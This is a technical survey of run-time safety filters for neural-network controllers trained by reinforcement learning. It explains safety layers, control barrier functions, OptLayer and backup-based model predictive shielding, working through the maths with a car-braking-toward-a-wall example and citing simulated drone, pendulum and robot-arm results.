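# Run-time safety filters for deep reinforcement learning policies: safety layers, backup actions and reachability analysis

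## Why a learned policy's actions are checked, and what a check must establish

A safety filter checks a controller's actions while the system is running and changes any action that could lead to a collision or another forbidden state. Papers also call it a shield, a safeguard or run-time assurance. Much of the current interest in these filters comes from cars, drones and robots controlled by neural networks trained with deep reinforcement learning. These networks often drive or fly well, but engineers can rarely prove in advance that the network will choose an acceptable action in every situation it might meet.

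### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning treats control as a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in a *state*, described by quantities, such as positions and speeds, that are enough to predict what can happen next. The controller chooses an *action*, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. The system then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

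*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, describes the reinforcement learning problem in its standard form, as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

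A high score in training is weak evidence of how well a policy will perform in states that training seldom reached. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, trained a network to race a simulated car on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three tracks with sharper corners and some right turns. The network crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With a safety filter, in a simulator that matched the filter's assumptions, it crashed in none.

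A policy that is safe in runs as long as those it was trained on can become unsafe in longer ones. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a network to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, in runs of 200 steps. The pole stayed within its permitted angle in every test of that length. In runs of 1,000 steps, the measured probability of safety was essentially zero, although the cart still scored well on distance travelled.

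Proving a deep network safe before it runs is difficult. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, point out that deep networks are hard to interpret, so it is hard to say anything meaningful about their behaviour, especially while they are still learning. A proof would also have to cover every state the system might start from, and Bastani notes that the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the proof fails, the engineer still has an unsafe network and no repair for it. A run-time check takes much less work because it covers only one proposed action from one known state.

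### Penalties and average limits

Taking points off the reward for each collision discourages a policy from risking one, but a finite penalty does not rule the risk out. Suppose a collision loses 1,000 points and a risky shortcut earns 1 point more than the safe route. The shortcut then raises the expected total whenever its chance of collision is below 1 in 1,000, so a policy that maximises that total will take it. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it.

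A penalty also has no effect until the learner has incurred it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) observe in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that an agent must violate a constraint often enough for the bad outcome to affect its estimates of earlier actions. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but could be expensive in a datacentre cooling plant, one of the systems they have in mind.

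They also tested penalties on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a bounded region, subtracting points whenever the object came within a chosen margin of the boundary. They tried six margin widths, with ten random seeds for each. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the number of violations followed no clear trend as the margin grew. They used one learning algorithm on four small problems, so a more thorough search over penalties might have done better. Any penalty found that way would still only discourage violations, without ruling them out.

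Krasowski and colleagues note that the approach can also fail if the designer leaves some detail of what counts as "unsafe" out of the reward, or if the policy learns to behave safely but neglects the task.

Constrained reinforcement learning is more careful, because it keeps safety separate from reward. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the learner looks for the highest expected reward among policies that satisfy

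E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

for some budget b. The trouble is the E, which stands for an average over all the runs the policy might produce. Let c be 1 in the step where a collision happens and 0 otherwise, ignore the discounting, and set b to 0.01. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies this constraint exactly.

Setting b, the limit on average cost, to zero would in theory rule out collisions, because non-negative costs average zero only if collisions have zero probability. In practice the learner must estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and a hundred runs without a crash could easily occur with a true crash rate of 1 per cent. Dalal and colleagues reject constrained policy optimisation, a well-known algorithm of this kind, because it keeps the policy within its limits only in expectation. They require the limits to hold in every state the system visits,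 including during training.

Penalties and cost budgets have the advantage of needing no model of the system, because the agent learns from experience what is dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues consider these methods promising where an unsafe action does no major damage. Where it does, the researchers ask for a *hard guarantee*, meaning that the system never breaks a safety rule, in training or in use, as long as stated assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker because it permits failure with some small probability δ, even when all its assumptions hold.

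### A state can break no rule and still be lost

A model f of the system maps the state x and the action u to the next state, f(x, u). The *constraint set* contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment, regardless of what happens next. For a car, it might be all the states in which the car is not colliding with anything.

A filter must check more than whether an action's next state lies in the constraint set, because a later violation may already be unavoidable from that state. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.1 s. Its shortest stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 5), or v²/10, which is 10 m at this speed. If an action leaves the car still travelling at 10 m/s and less than 10 m from the wall, the car can no longer stop in time, even though it has not yet hit the wall.

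If the car is instead 8 m from the wall, it will hit the wall even with the brakes fully on. But after 0.1 s of full braking, it is 7.025 m away and moving at 9.5 m/s, which breaks no rule. A filter that checks only one step ahead would detect no violation for eleven steps in a row, and the car would reach the wall just after the eleventh, at about 4.5 m/s.

An action that violates no constraint now can still bring the system to a state from which no later action avoids failure. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control and uses the example of a car approaching stopped traffic. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the case of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

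For the car, a single number separates the hopeless states from the others. Define the *stopping margin* as the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance:

m = d − v²/10

where d is in metres and v in metres per second. Borquez and Fisac use the same term for the room a car would have left if it started braking now. When m is zero or more, the car can still stop in time. When m is negative, it cannot.

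If the car applies acceleration u for one step (negative u means braking) and does not stop during that step, the margin shrinks by (1 + u/5) times the distance the car travels in the step. Under full braking, u is −5, so the factor is zero and the margin does not change. At constant speed, the margin shrinks by one metre for every metre the car travels. The table applies this formula to a car at 10 m/s.

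| Distance to the wall | Stopping margin | In the constraint set? | Can still stop? | Actions for the next 0.1 s that keep a stop possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 2 m | yes | yes | any braking, constant speed, or accelerating at up to about 4.7 m/s² |
| 11 m | 1 m | yes | yes | constant speed or any braking |
| 10.5 m | 0.5 m | yes | yes | braking at about 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | yes | yes | full braking only |
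| 8 m | −2 m | yes | no | none |

At 10.5 m the car can still stop in time, but after one more step at constant speed it could not. The filter therefore has to act at this step, even though the car still appears safe.

### Sets that the system never has to leave

A set of states is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in it, some action leads to a next state that is also in it. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way for systems that move in discrete steps. Some controller can then keep the system inside the set forever. If the set lies within the constraint set, that controller never breaks a rule.

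Finding some set of this kind is often easy, but the size of the set matters most. A car parked clear of the wall can stay parked, so the parked states form such a set. Hsu and colleagues remark that customers might return a robot confined to a set like this because it doesn't do anything.

The largest controlled invariant set inside the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. It contains exactly the states from which failure is still avoidable. In the wall example, these are the states with a stopping margin of zero or more, because full braking preserves the margin and no other action stops the car in a shorter distance. Few real systems have a kernel that can be written as a short formula. Wang and colleagues computed one numerically for a model car with five state variables on a race track. Much as the wall formula would suggest, the kernel shrinks away from the edges of the track as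 speed increases.

The literature uses "safe set" loosely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the constraint set, while Hsu and Wang and their colleagues keep it for a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. The car at 8 m is in the safe set under the first definition but not the second, because it can no longer avoid leaving the constraint set.

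### The induction behind every hard guarantee

A filtered system has a *nominal policy*, here the neural network, which pursues the task but has no safety guarantee. Many filters also have a *backup policy*, a simpler controller that takes over when the filter rejects the nominal action, for example by braking to a stop. Hsu and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback that is the backup policy or an equivalent, and a rule for intervening. The rule may switch to the fallback or only adjust the proposed action. They argue that every safety filter relies on some kind of fallback, even if that fallback never runs.

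The guarantee comes from a short induction. Let S be a controlled invariant set inside the constraint set.

1. The system starts in a state that belongs to S.
2. Whenever the current state belongs to S, at least one action leads to a next state in S, because that is what controlled invariance means. The filter accepts the nominal action if it has this property, and otherwise puts in its place an action that does. Either way the next state belongs to S.

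The state therefore stays in S at every step, and since S lies inside the constraint set, the system never violates a constraint. This holds because the system starts in a state with a safe continuation and the filter accepts only actions that preserve one.

Bastani proves his filter safe by this induction. His S is the set of states from which the backup policy can bring the system to a safe resting state within a fixed number of steps. The filter accepts the nominal action if it leads to a state in S. Otherwise, the backup policy takes the next step of a recovery that was already available. Krasowski and colleagues use the same induction for runs of limited length. Hsu and colleagues' general theorem adds disturbances such as wind, and requires the next state to stay in the set for every disturbance within an assumed bound.

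The safety argument does not depend on the neural network. A network with random weights is as safe behind the filter as a trained one, though far less useful, so the guarantee can cover training from the first step.

Looking one step ahead is not enough in general, because the constraint set need not be controlled invariant. When the car is half a metre from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, it is still in the constraint set, but it travels 0.975 m in the next step even under full braking. No acceptable action exists, so the second line of the induction fails.

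The argument requires that the car can still stop when the filter is switched on, and that the filter's model is accurate. A filter switched on when the car is already 8 m from the wall cannot stop it in time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, and a filter designed for 5 m/s² will brake too late. The filter must also check the car's path between decisions. At 10 m/s the car travels a metre from one decision to the next, so a filter that checks only the positions at the decision times could miss a thin post.

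The choice of S determines how often the filter overrides the policy. If S is the whole viability kernel, the filter overrides only actions that would make failure unavoidable. A smaller S makes it also reject some safe actions, a fault known as *conservatism*. Krasowski and colleagues allow their check to reject a safe action but never to approve an unsafe one.

### Four positions and three disputes

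Researchers disagree about what the check should establish. Dalal and colleagues argue that in many physical systems it is enough for the next state to satisfy the constraint, with some slack for inertia. They place a *safety layer* after the policy network that makes the smallest correction needed to meet this condition. Bastani argues that the filter should accept an action only if a backup manoeuvre remains possible afterwards. In Reachability-based Trajectory Design, Shreyas Kousik, Ram Vasudevan and their co-workers check a whole planned trajectory and reject it unless every motion it could produce under bounded error can end in a stop without a collision. Fisac, Claire Tomlin and their colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute in advance the largest set of states from which the system can be kept safe, and intervene when the system reaches the edge of that set.

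With a perfect model of the car and the wall, the last three could all set the boundary at a stopping margin of zero, because braking is the only way to avoid a collision. If the car can also steer around the wall, their boundaries differ. A filter whose only backup is straight-line braking still has its boundary at 10 m, while the viability kernel includes closer states from which a swerve would clear the wall.

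The first dispute is over what the guarantees depend on. Fisac and colleagues say that every model-based guarantee is only as good as its model, and that designers risk setting error bounds so wide that they restrict the policy or so narrow that the system's real behavior falls outside them. Dalal and colleagues learn a one-step model from logged data, whereas Bastani assumes known, deterministic dynamics and accurate perception.

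Second, a check takes computing time and reduces performance. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for computing the full viability kernel on a grid at about six continuous state variables, and most robots have more. Checks that need less computation usually leave out part of the kernel, so they restrict the policy more than safety requires.

A filter also affects learning, because a policy trained behind one is trained on the results of actions it did not select. Dalal and colleagues found that their agents learned faster with the filter, and that in the spaceship tasks the unfiltered agents never learned a reasonable policy. Krasowski and colleagues found that the outcome depends partly on whether the filter replaces an unsafe action, moves it to the nearest safe one, or restricts the policy to safe actions from the start.

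## Correcting each action so that the next step satisfies the constraint

Engineers who want a learned policy to run a physical plant often have sensors and written limits but no accurate model. A datacentre cooling system, for example, has maximum temperatures and pressures, and its logs record what followed each past action. Engineers can rarely recover the rule behind those actions from the logs, because human operators and complicated older software chose them. Dalal and colleagues designed their safety layer for this situation. It learns from single logged steps, regardless of how the action was chosen, and corrects a proposed action with a few multiplications.

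The argument for correcting actions one step at a time relies on two properties of physical systems. Temperatures, pressures and positions change smoothly, so the effect of an action over one short step is approximately linear. The consequences of actions are also fairly short-lived, so a correction made one or a few steps before a limit is early enough. If both hold, the filter does not need to predict the distant future.

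### Learning how an action moves the signal

Dalal and colleagues call each measured quantity that has a limit a *safety signal*. Let c be its present value, c′ its value one step later, and C its upper limit. Their model is

c′ ≈ c + g(s)·a

where s is the state and a is the action, a list of one or more numbers. The vector g(s) has one entry for each number in the action, and each entry is the amount by which the signal rises per unit of that part of the action. A small neural network computes g from the state. The prediction can therefore depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is always linear in the action.

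They first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It worked, but finding the nearest acceptable action required a gradient search at every decision, which was slow, numerically unstable and could stop at a poor solution.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the squared error (c′ − c − g(s)·a)² over the logged steps. For each task they generated logs by letting an agent act at random for 1,000 episodes, and trained a separate network for each limit, for which ten hidden neurons were enough. They trained these networks before reinforcement learning began and found no benefit in continuing afterwards. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for simulated driving, instead trains the linear model alongside the policy, because a changing policy reaches situations that old data may not cover.

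### The smallest correction, in closed form

Suppose the policy proposes the action a₀. The layer looks for the closest action whose predicted signal stays within the limit:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. With one constraint, the solution takes four steps.

1. Predict the signal for a₀. If c + g·a₀ ≤ C, keep a₀.
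2. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, where c + g·a = C.
3. The shortest route to the limit runs along g, because moving the action at right angles to g leaves the signal unchanged. So a = a₀ − λg for some positive number λ, known as the Lagrange multiplier.
4. Put this into the equation in step 2. It becomes c + g·a₀ − λ(g·g) = C, which gives λ = (c + g·a₀ − C)/(g·g).

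That fraction's numerator is how far the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero and leaves the action unchanged.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, its limit is 0.9, the action is a single number and g = 0.1. If the policy proposes 1.0, the predicted signal is 0.95, which is 0.05 too high, so λ = 0.05/0.1² = 5. The corrected action is 1.0 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and its predicted signal is 0.9.

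When there are several limits, the layer computes a multiplier for each and applies only the correction with the largest one.

### Four simulated tasks without a violation

In two of the four test tasks, the policy sets the velocity of a ball, which moves along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. A target jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the other two tasks, the policy fires thrusters to steer a spaceship along a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing a boundary ends the episode. Dalal and colleagues trained every agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm whose network outputs an action directly.

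The layer enforced tighter limits than the true boundaries, to leave room to turn away when the object had momentum. The ball could move between 0 and 1 on each axis, but the layer enforced 0.1 to 0.9. The spaceship's corridor was 1 unit wide, and its limits lay 0.05 inside each wall.

With the safety layer, no agent crossed a true boundary in any of the four tasks across ten random seeds. Reward shaping, which penalizes agents, failed to prevent crossings in the same tasks and also lowered the spaceship agents' returns below those of plain DDPG.

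The size of the collision penalty can strongly affect what a robot arm learns. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with 1,000 points it stayed near its starting position and ignored most targets.

The result of zero violations is impressive but narrow. Dalal and colleagues counted violations only in evaluation episodes, after a random logging phase in which an agent could run into the boundary. In a real plant, they expect a cautious backup controller to take over before that happens. All four regions were also simple shapes with fixed walls.

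### What the closed form takes for granted

The formula corrects for only one limit at a time. Suppose two signals are both at 0.85, and each has a limit of 0.9. The first responds only to the first part of the action, with g = (0.1, 0), and the second only to the second part, with g = (0, 0.1). The policy proposes (1, 1), as it might when the ball is heading into a corner. Both multipliers are 5, but the layer applies only one of them. If it applies the first, the action becomes (0.5, 1) and the second signal rises to 0.95, which is over its limit.

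Dalal and colleagues saw no problems at corners, possibly in part because of their margins. A ball at 0.95 is past the tightened limit but still inside the true boundary at 1, so the layer can correct it at the next step. They also suggest treating the distance to the nearer of two walls as a single signal, or trying every combination of constraints that could apply together.

The formula also assumes that an acceptable action exists and that the machine can carry it out. The quadratic program contains no actuator limits. If a signal has reached 0.95 and g is 0.01, the formula changes a proposed action of 0 to −5, which a thruster with a range of −1 to 1 cannot carry out.

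*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) applies the layer to several agents at once and drops this assumption, on the grounds that dynamical systems do not guarantee a solution. It uses a numerical solver with *slack variables*, which allow violations, with a large penalty, when no action meets every constraint. The solver therefore always returns an action, but it no longer guarantees zero violations.

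The model also has no term for motion that continues without control input, so it predicts c′ = c when a = 0. This is about right for the ball, because the action is its velocity and a zero action stops it. It is wrong for the spaceship, which can keep drifting towards a wall with its engines off. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how drift near a boundary can worsen a constraint even with no control action.

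Dalal and colleagues tried logs in which the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode. The model fitted these logs better, yet the safety layer performed worse, and they concluded that varied data matter more than a low prediction error. The missing term may explain this result. In the spaceship tasks, a ship that has been thrusting left for a while is also moving left, so the network could attribute movement caused by momentum to the thrust. It would then overestimate the effect of one step of thrust, and the layer would correct too little. When the agent draws a new action at every step, thrust and momentum are unrelated, so this error averages out.

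### Why the check can act too late for a car

The car from the wall example has far more momentum than the ball. It travels at 10 m/s, can brake at up to 5 m/s² and updates its action every 0.1 s. The signal is now the distance to the wall, which has a lower limit instead of an upper one. Over one step, an acceleration u shortens this distance by an extra 0.005u metres, and a model trained on random accelerations would learn roughly that coefficient.

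At constant speed u is zero, so the model predicts that the distance will not change, but the car moves a metre closer. If the limit is the wall, the layer lets the car drive into it. Adding the missing drift term hardly helps, because the layer would then intervene only when the car was less than a metre away, and the car needs 10 m to stop.

A margin can fix this at one speed. Suppose the layer requires 11 m of clearance. The cruising car gets at most a metre closer than that before the next decision. The braking calculated from the formula is then far more than the car can produce, so the car brakes as hard as it can and stops in time.

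At 20 m/s, however, the car needs 40 m to stop and covers 2 m between decisions, so the margin has to be 42 m. A layer with that margin would also brake hard whenever a car moving at 1 m/s came within 42 m of the wall, although that car could stop in 10 cm. Dalal and colleagues set the spaceship's margin so that corrections would begin a few steps before a wall, which was enough in their tasks.

A one-step check works for the car if it constrains the stopping margin, d − v²/10, instead of the distance d, because full braking always preserves that margin.

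### OptLayer and constraints written by hand

Engineers who know their machine well can write the constraints themselves. Pham and colleagues did this in OptLayer, which appeared a few months before the safety layer. Like the safety layer, OptLayer comes after the policy network and finds the acceptable action nearest to the network's output, but it solves the quadratic program with every constraint included. It uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution by solving a series of linear equations, and runs ten iterations for each decision.

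They tested it on a six-joint industrial arm, where an action is a small change in each joint angle. Software generated 36 constraints on the joints' positions, speeds and torques from the kind of description file that robot manufacturers often publish. Another 20 constraints prevented collisions, and for these the researchers drew a simple convex shape around each part of the arm by hand.

The collision rule applies once the distance d between two objects falls below a chosen "influence distance" D:

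rate of change of d ≥ −ξ (d − d₀)/(D − d₀)

Here d₀ is the smallest distance allowed and ξ is the top approach speed. The arm may approach at speed ξ when it is D away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at d₀.

In 7,000 simulated training episodes with the layer in place, the arm never collided under any of the three training methods. A real arm then spent six hours learning to reach a target beside a cake and never touched the cake.

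Dalal and colleagues object that an iterative solver requires a lot of computation and that the constraints need expert knowledge. The first objection is weak here, since OptLayer added about 4 ms per step for an arm that receives a command every 100 ms. The second is harder to answer, because Pham and colleagues acknowledge that constraints are difficult to write when the machine's dynamics are uncertain, and that a collision rule works only if the vision system locates the obstacle correctly.

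### Control barrier functions

OptLayer's collision rule limits how fast the arm may approach as well as how close it may come. Control barrier functions apply the same idea much more generally. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define them for systems whose rate of change is a drift term plus a term linear in the action u. Choose a function h of the state and let the safe set be all states where h ≥ 0. Then h is a *control barrier function* if in every state some permitted action satisfies

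ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive rate, unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning.

Under this rule h can shrink, but no faster than exponential decay. If it starts at a positive value h₀, then after time t it is at least h₀e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the rule keeps the state in the safe set, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish at the set's edge. Earlier versions never let h fall, which would stop a car from approaching a wall even from a kilometre away. If a disturbance makes h negative, −γh becomes positive, and the newer condition requires the controller to bring h back up.

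To use the function as a filter, the controller chooses, from the actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the proposed action. The inequality is linear in the action, so with one constraint and no actuator limits, the solution has the same closed form as the safety layer's correction. But the inequality includes the drift, and a well-chosen h already accounts for what must happen later.

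For the car, let h be the stopping margin, d − v²/10. The distance falls at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/5 = −v(1 + u/5)

Setting this to be at least −γh and solving for u gives

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1)

When the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, h is 2 m. With γ = 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 5(0.2 − 1) = −4 m/s², so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. With γ = 10 per second, the limit is 5(2 − 1) = 5 m/s², so the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s².

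| γ (per second) | Where a car cruising at 10 m/s must start to brake | What the rule allows at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m from the wall | braking at 4 m/s² or more |
| 5 | 12 m | constant speed or any braking |
| 10 | 11 m | accelerating at up to 5 m/s², or anything less |

All three settings protect the same set of states. A small γ makes the car brake early and gently, while a large γ leaves the policy's actions unchanged for longer and then makes the car brake harder.

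The proof assumes that the controller can adjust the action continuously. If the car at 12 m accelerates at 5 m/s² for a whole 0.1 s step, it uses up 2.05 m of stopping margin and has only 2 m. A version for discrete steps avoids this by limiting the next value directly:

h′ ≥ (1 − η)h

where η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the rule only requires the next stopping margin to be zero or more, and the limit at 12 m falls to just under 4.8 m/s².

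### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

The formula for the car was easy to write because full braking is obviously the best way to avoid the wall. If an engineer used the distance instead, h = d, then ḣ = −v however hard the car brakes, so the action does not appear in the inequality. A fast car close to the wall would violate the inequality, and no action could immediately restore it. The distance is therefore not a control barrier function for this car.

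A valid h describes a controlled invariant set. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse, that under mild conditions any bounded set that a controller can keep the system inside has a barrier function. Finding the function is thus about as hard as finding the set, which requires showing that every state in it has a suitable action within the actuators' limits. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, say that this process scales poorly with the number of state variables and often produces overly cautious behaviour.

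In one example, a simulated drone with ten state variables must fly a vertical loop of radius 1.5 m without crossing a ceiling. Turning the drone changes its height only indirectly, by redirecting its thrust, so the barrier condition tested for comparison could adjust the thrust but not the turning rates. It kept the drone below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, but the typical position error was 3.71 m.

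*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) applies the discrete-step rule using a partly wrong model. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, learns the part of the dynamics missing from the model. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold even if the error is several standard deviations worse than estimated. A slack variable with a very large penalty, such as 10¹², guarantees that the solver always has an answer. The state stays in the safe set with a chosen high probability if the slack is never needed, but the guarantee covers only a somewhat larger set if the slack is needed and stays bounded.

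In the first test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the model's values for its mass and length were both 40 per cent too high. The filtered pendulum never left the safe region during training, whereas unfiltered agents left it by a wide margin. In the second test, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep gaps of at least 2 m. The filtered agents always kept this distance, while unfiltered ones crashed in almost every trial, even late in training.

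Cheng and colleagues used only barrier functions that are linear in the state, which can be more restrictive than necessary. For the car and the wall, at speeds up to 10 m/s, the least restrictive linear barrier is d − 2v. It requires 20 m of clearance at 10 m/s, twice the stopping distance, and 10 m at 5 m/s, where the car can stop in 2.5 m. They also state that they assumed a valid safe set from the start and that computing one is difficult.

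### What has replaced the 2018 layer

Recent filters still move each action to a nearby acceptable one. Most of the changes since 2018 concern what counts as acceptable.

*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original. Its layer corrects the three torques that turn a drone, subject to four limits on tilt and a fifth condition that makes errors in tilt and spin decay. Its prediction includes drift, which the 2018 model omits. Since there are three torques, at most three independent constraints can bind at once, which leaves 26 possible combinations of binding constraints. The layer solves each in closed form and picks the valid answer nearest to the proposed torque.

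On the flight path used in training, the drone never exceeded its 60° roll limit. When it started far from the path, it rolled to as much as 99.9°, even though the program had a solution at every step. The program does not limit torque, so some solutions may have required more than the motors could produce. Cesareo and colleagues suggest including starts far from the path in training.

A walking robot can stumble and then fall many time steps later. For this reason, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) call one-step constraints myopic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They train a group of networks to predict whether the robot will still be upright after a set number of time steps, and apply a barrier-style rule to that prediction. In simulation, a four-legged robot completed more runs under noise and pushes with this filter than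 with no filter or a learned barrier function. Predicting 25 time steps (half a second) ahead worked best. At 50 time steps, the predictions were harder to learn and the filter tended to become too cautious.

Ju and colleagues also compute the correction with a closed formula, but they shrink it when the networks disagree. This stops the filter from making large changes based on an unreliable prediction. It can also weaken the filter when a correction is needed. In their example run, disagreement peaked just as the predicted safety dropped. The method gives no hard guarantee because it depends on what the networks have learned.

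Researchers who want a guarantee now judge an action by whether the constraints can still be satisfied afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), an action is safe only if some policy can satisfy them at every later time. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues balance a pendulum and a drone by allowing only actions that keep the next state in a controlled invariant set despite bounded disturbances. They also show that moving an action to the nearest safe one blocks part of the training signal. Yun and colleagues derive their constraints from a simulated backup manoeuvre, which produces up to 312 inequalities for the drone. The correction therefore has no closed form, but each decision still takes only 0.82 ms.

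Direct limits on the action are still used for large robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) covers models that build an action through many small refinements, and scales back any refinement that would take the action outside the permitted region. People still have to specify that region, using knowledge of the task or the range of actions in demonstrations.

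## Accepting an action only while a backup manoeuvre remains possible

Large sets of states that a system never has to leave are hard to find, but small ones are usually easy to find, such as the states of a hovering drone. Backup-based filters start from such a small set, the *terminal set*, and a simple controller that steers the system towards it. At run time, the filter simulates that controller from the state the system is about to enter. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in the terminal set, the controller can still bring the system to safety, so the filter accepts the neural network's action.

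The idea predates deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and his co-workers developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller that engineers cannot fully verify with a simple one that they can verify. The complex controller runs the plant while the state stays inside a region from which the simple one can recover. At the edge of that region, decision logic switches to the simple controller. Simplex designers normally compute the recovery region beforehand, which is practical for a fixed plant but hard for a car that meets a new arrangement of obstacles on every street. Later backup filters mostly test recovery by simulation instead.

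### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's version, *model predictive shielding*, is the plainest. At every step, the filter does three things.

1. It simulates the network's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. It accepts the proposed action if the simulated path reaches the terminal set without breaking a rule on the way. If the path breaks a rule, or the N steps run out, the filter applies the backup policy's action instead.

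Suppose the car is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², with a decision every 0.1 s. The network proposes accelerating at 3 m/s². In one step the car would travel 1.015 m and reach 10.3 m/s. It would then need 10.3²/10, or 10.61 m, to stop, for a total of 11.62 m. The filter accepts the acceleration if the wall is 12 m away, which leaves 38 cm to spare, but if the wall is 11.5 m away it rejects the acceleration and brakes at the full 5 m/s².

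At 11.5 m the car could safely have accelerated at about 2.4 m/s², but shielding can only apply the network's action or the backup's. This can make the ride jerky. If the network keeps proposing 3 m/s², the filter brakes hard for two steps, allows one step of acceleration, and then brakes to a stop.

The computation per decision grows only in proportion to N, the length of the simulated recovery. Bastani adds that a designer can safely put a time limit on the simulation and reject the action if time runs out, because the recovery approved at the previous step is still available. The filter also handles new obstacles without extra difficulty, because it simulates the recovery among whatever obstacles the sensors currently detect.

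### What a backup policy needs

Bastani's backup combines a *recovery policy*, which steers the robot towards a state in which it can rest, with an *equilibrium policy*, which keeps it there. For a walking robot, resting means standing upright and still. The robot rarely has to stop completely, because the filter returns control to the network as soon as the network's action passes the check again.

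The recovery policy can be any policy, including a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It needs no safety proof because the filter tests each recovery in simulation before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the filter reject more actions but does not make the filter less safe.

The equilibrium policy does need a safety proof, which is harder for an unstable system such as a pole balanced on a cart than for a parked car. For the pole, Bastani uses a linear–quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law that makes the action a fixed linear function of the state. The regulator has an associated quadratic function V that would never increase along any path if the dynamics were exactly linear. Because the true dynamics are nonlinear, an optimisation program looks for a level ε such that V provably never increases from one step to the next anywhere in the region V ≤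 ε, and every state in the region satisfies the safety constraints. A state that starts in this region therefore stays in it, so the region can serve as the terminal set.

The proof also requires polynomial dynamics. The dynamics of the cart and pole are not polynomial, so Bastani replaces them with a fifth-degree polynomial approximation. The guarantee therefore applies only to the approximation, although Bastani considers it accurate enough for safety to hold in practice.

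In the cart-and-pole test, the shield simulated recoveries of up to 100 steps. It kept the pole within its limit throughout 100 random runs, both at the 200 steps used in training and at 1,000 steps, where the network failed without the shield. The cart covered less distance with the shield than without it. A version of the shield without a recovery policy was just as safe but nearly useless, because the cart could never leave the small region around perfect balance.

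### Using the backup to limit the action

The simulated recovery can also supply a barrier function. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the set of all states from which the backup reaches the terminal set within a time T without violating a constraint. This set is controlled invariant because following the backup keeps the system inside it. Every state along a recovery can still reach the terminal set within T, and the backup then keeps the system there.

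To describe the set, they use two functions that engineers can usually write down. One, h₁, is non-negative inside the constraint set, and the other, h₂, is non-negative inside the terminal set. The barrier function is then

h(x) = the smaller of: the lowest value of h₁ along the backup path from x, and the value of h₂ at the end of that path

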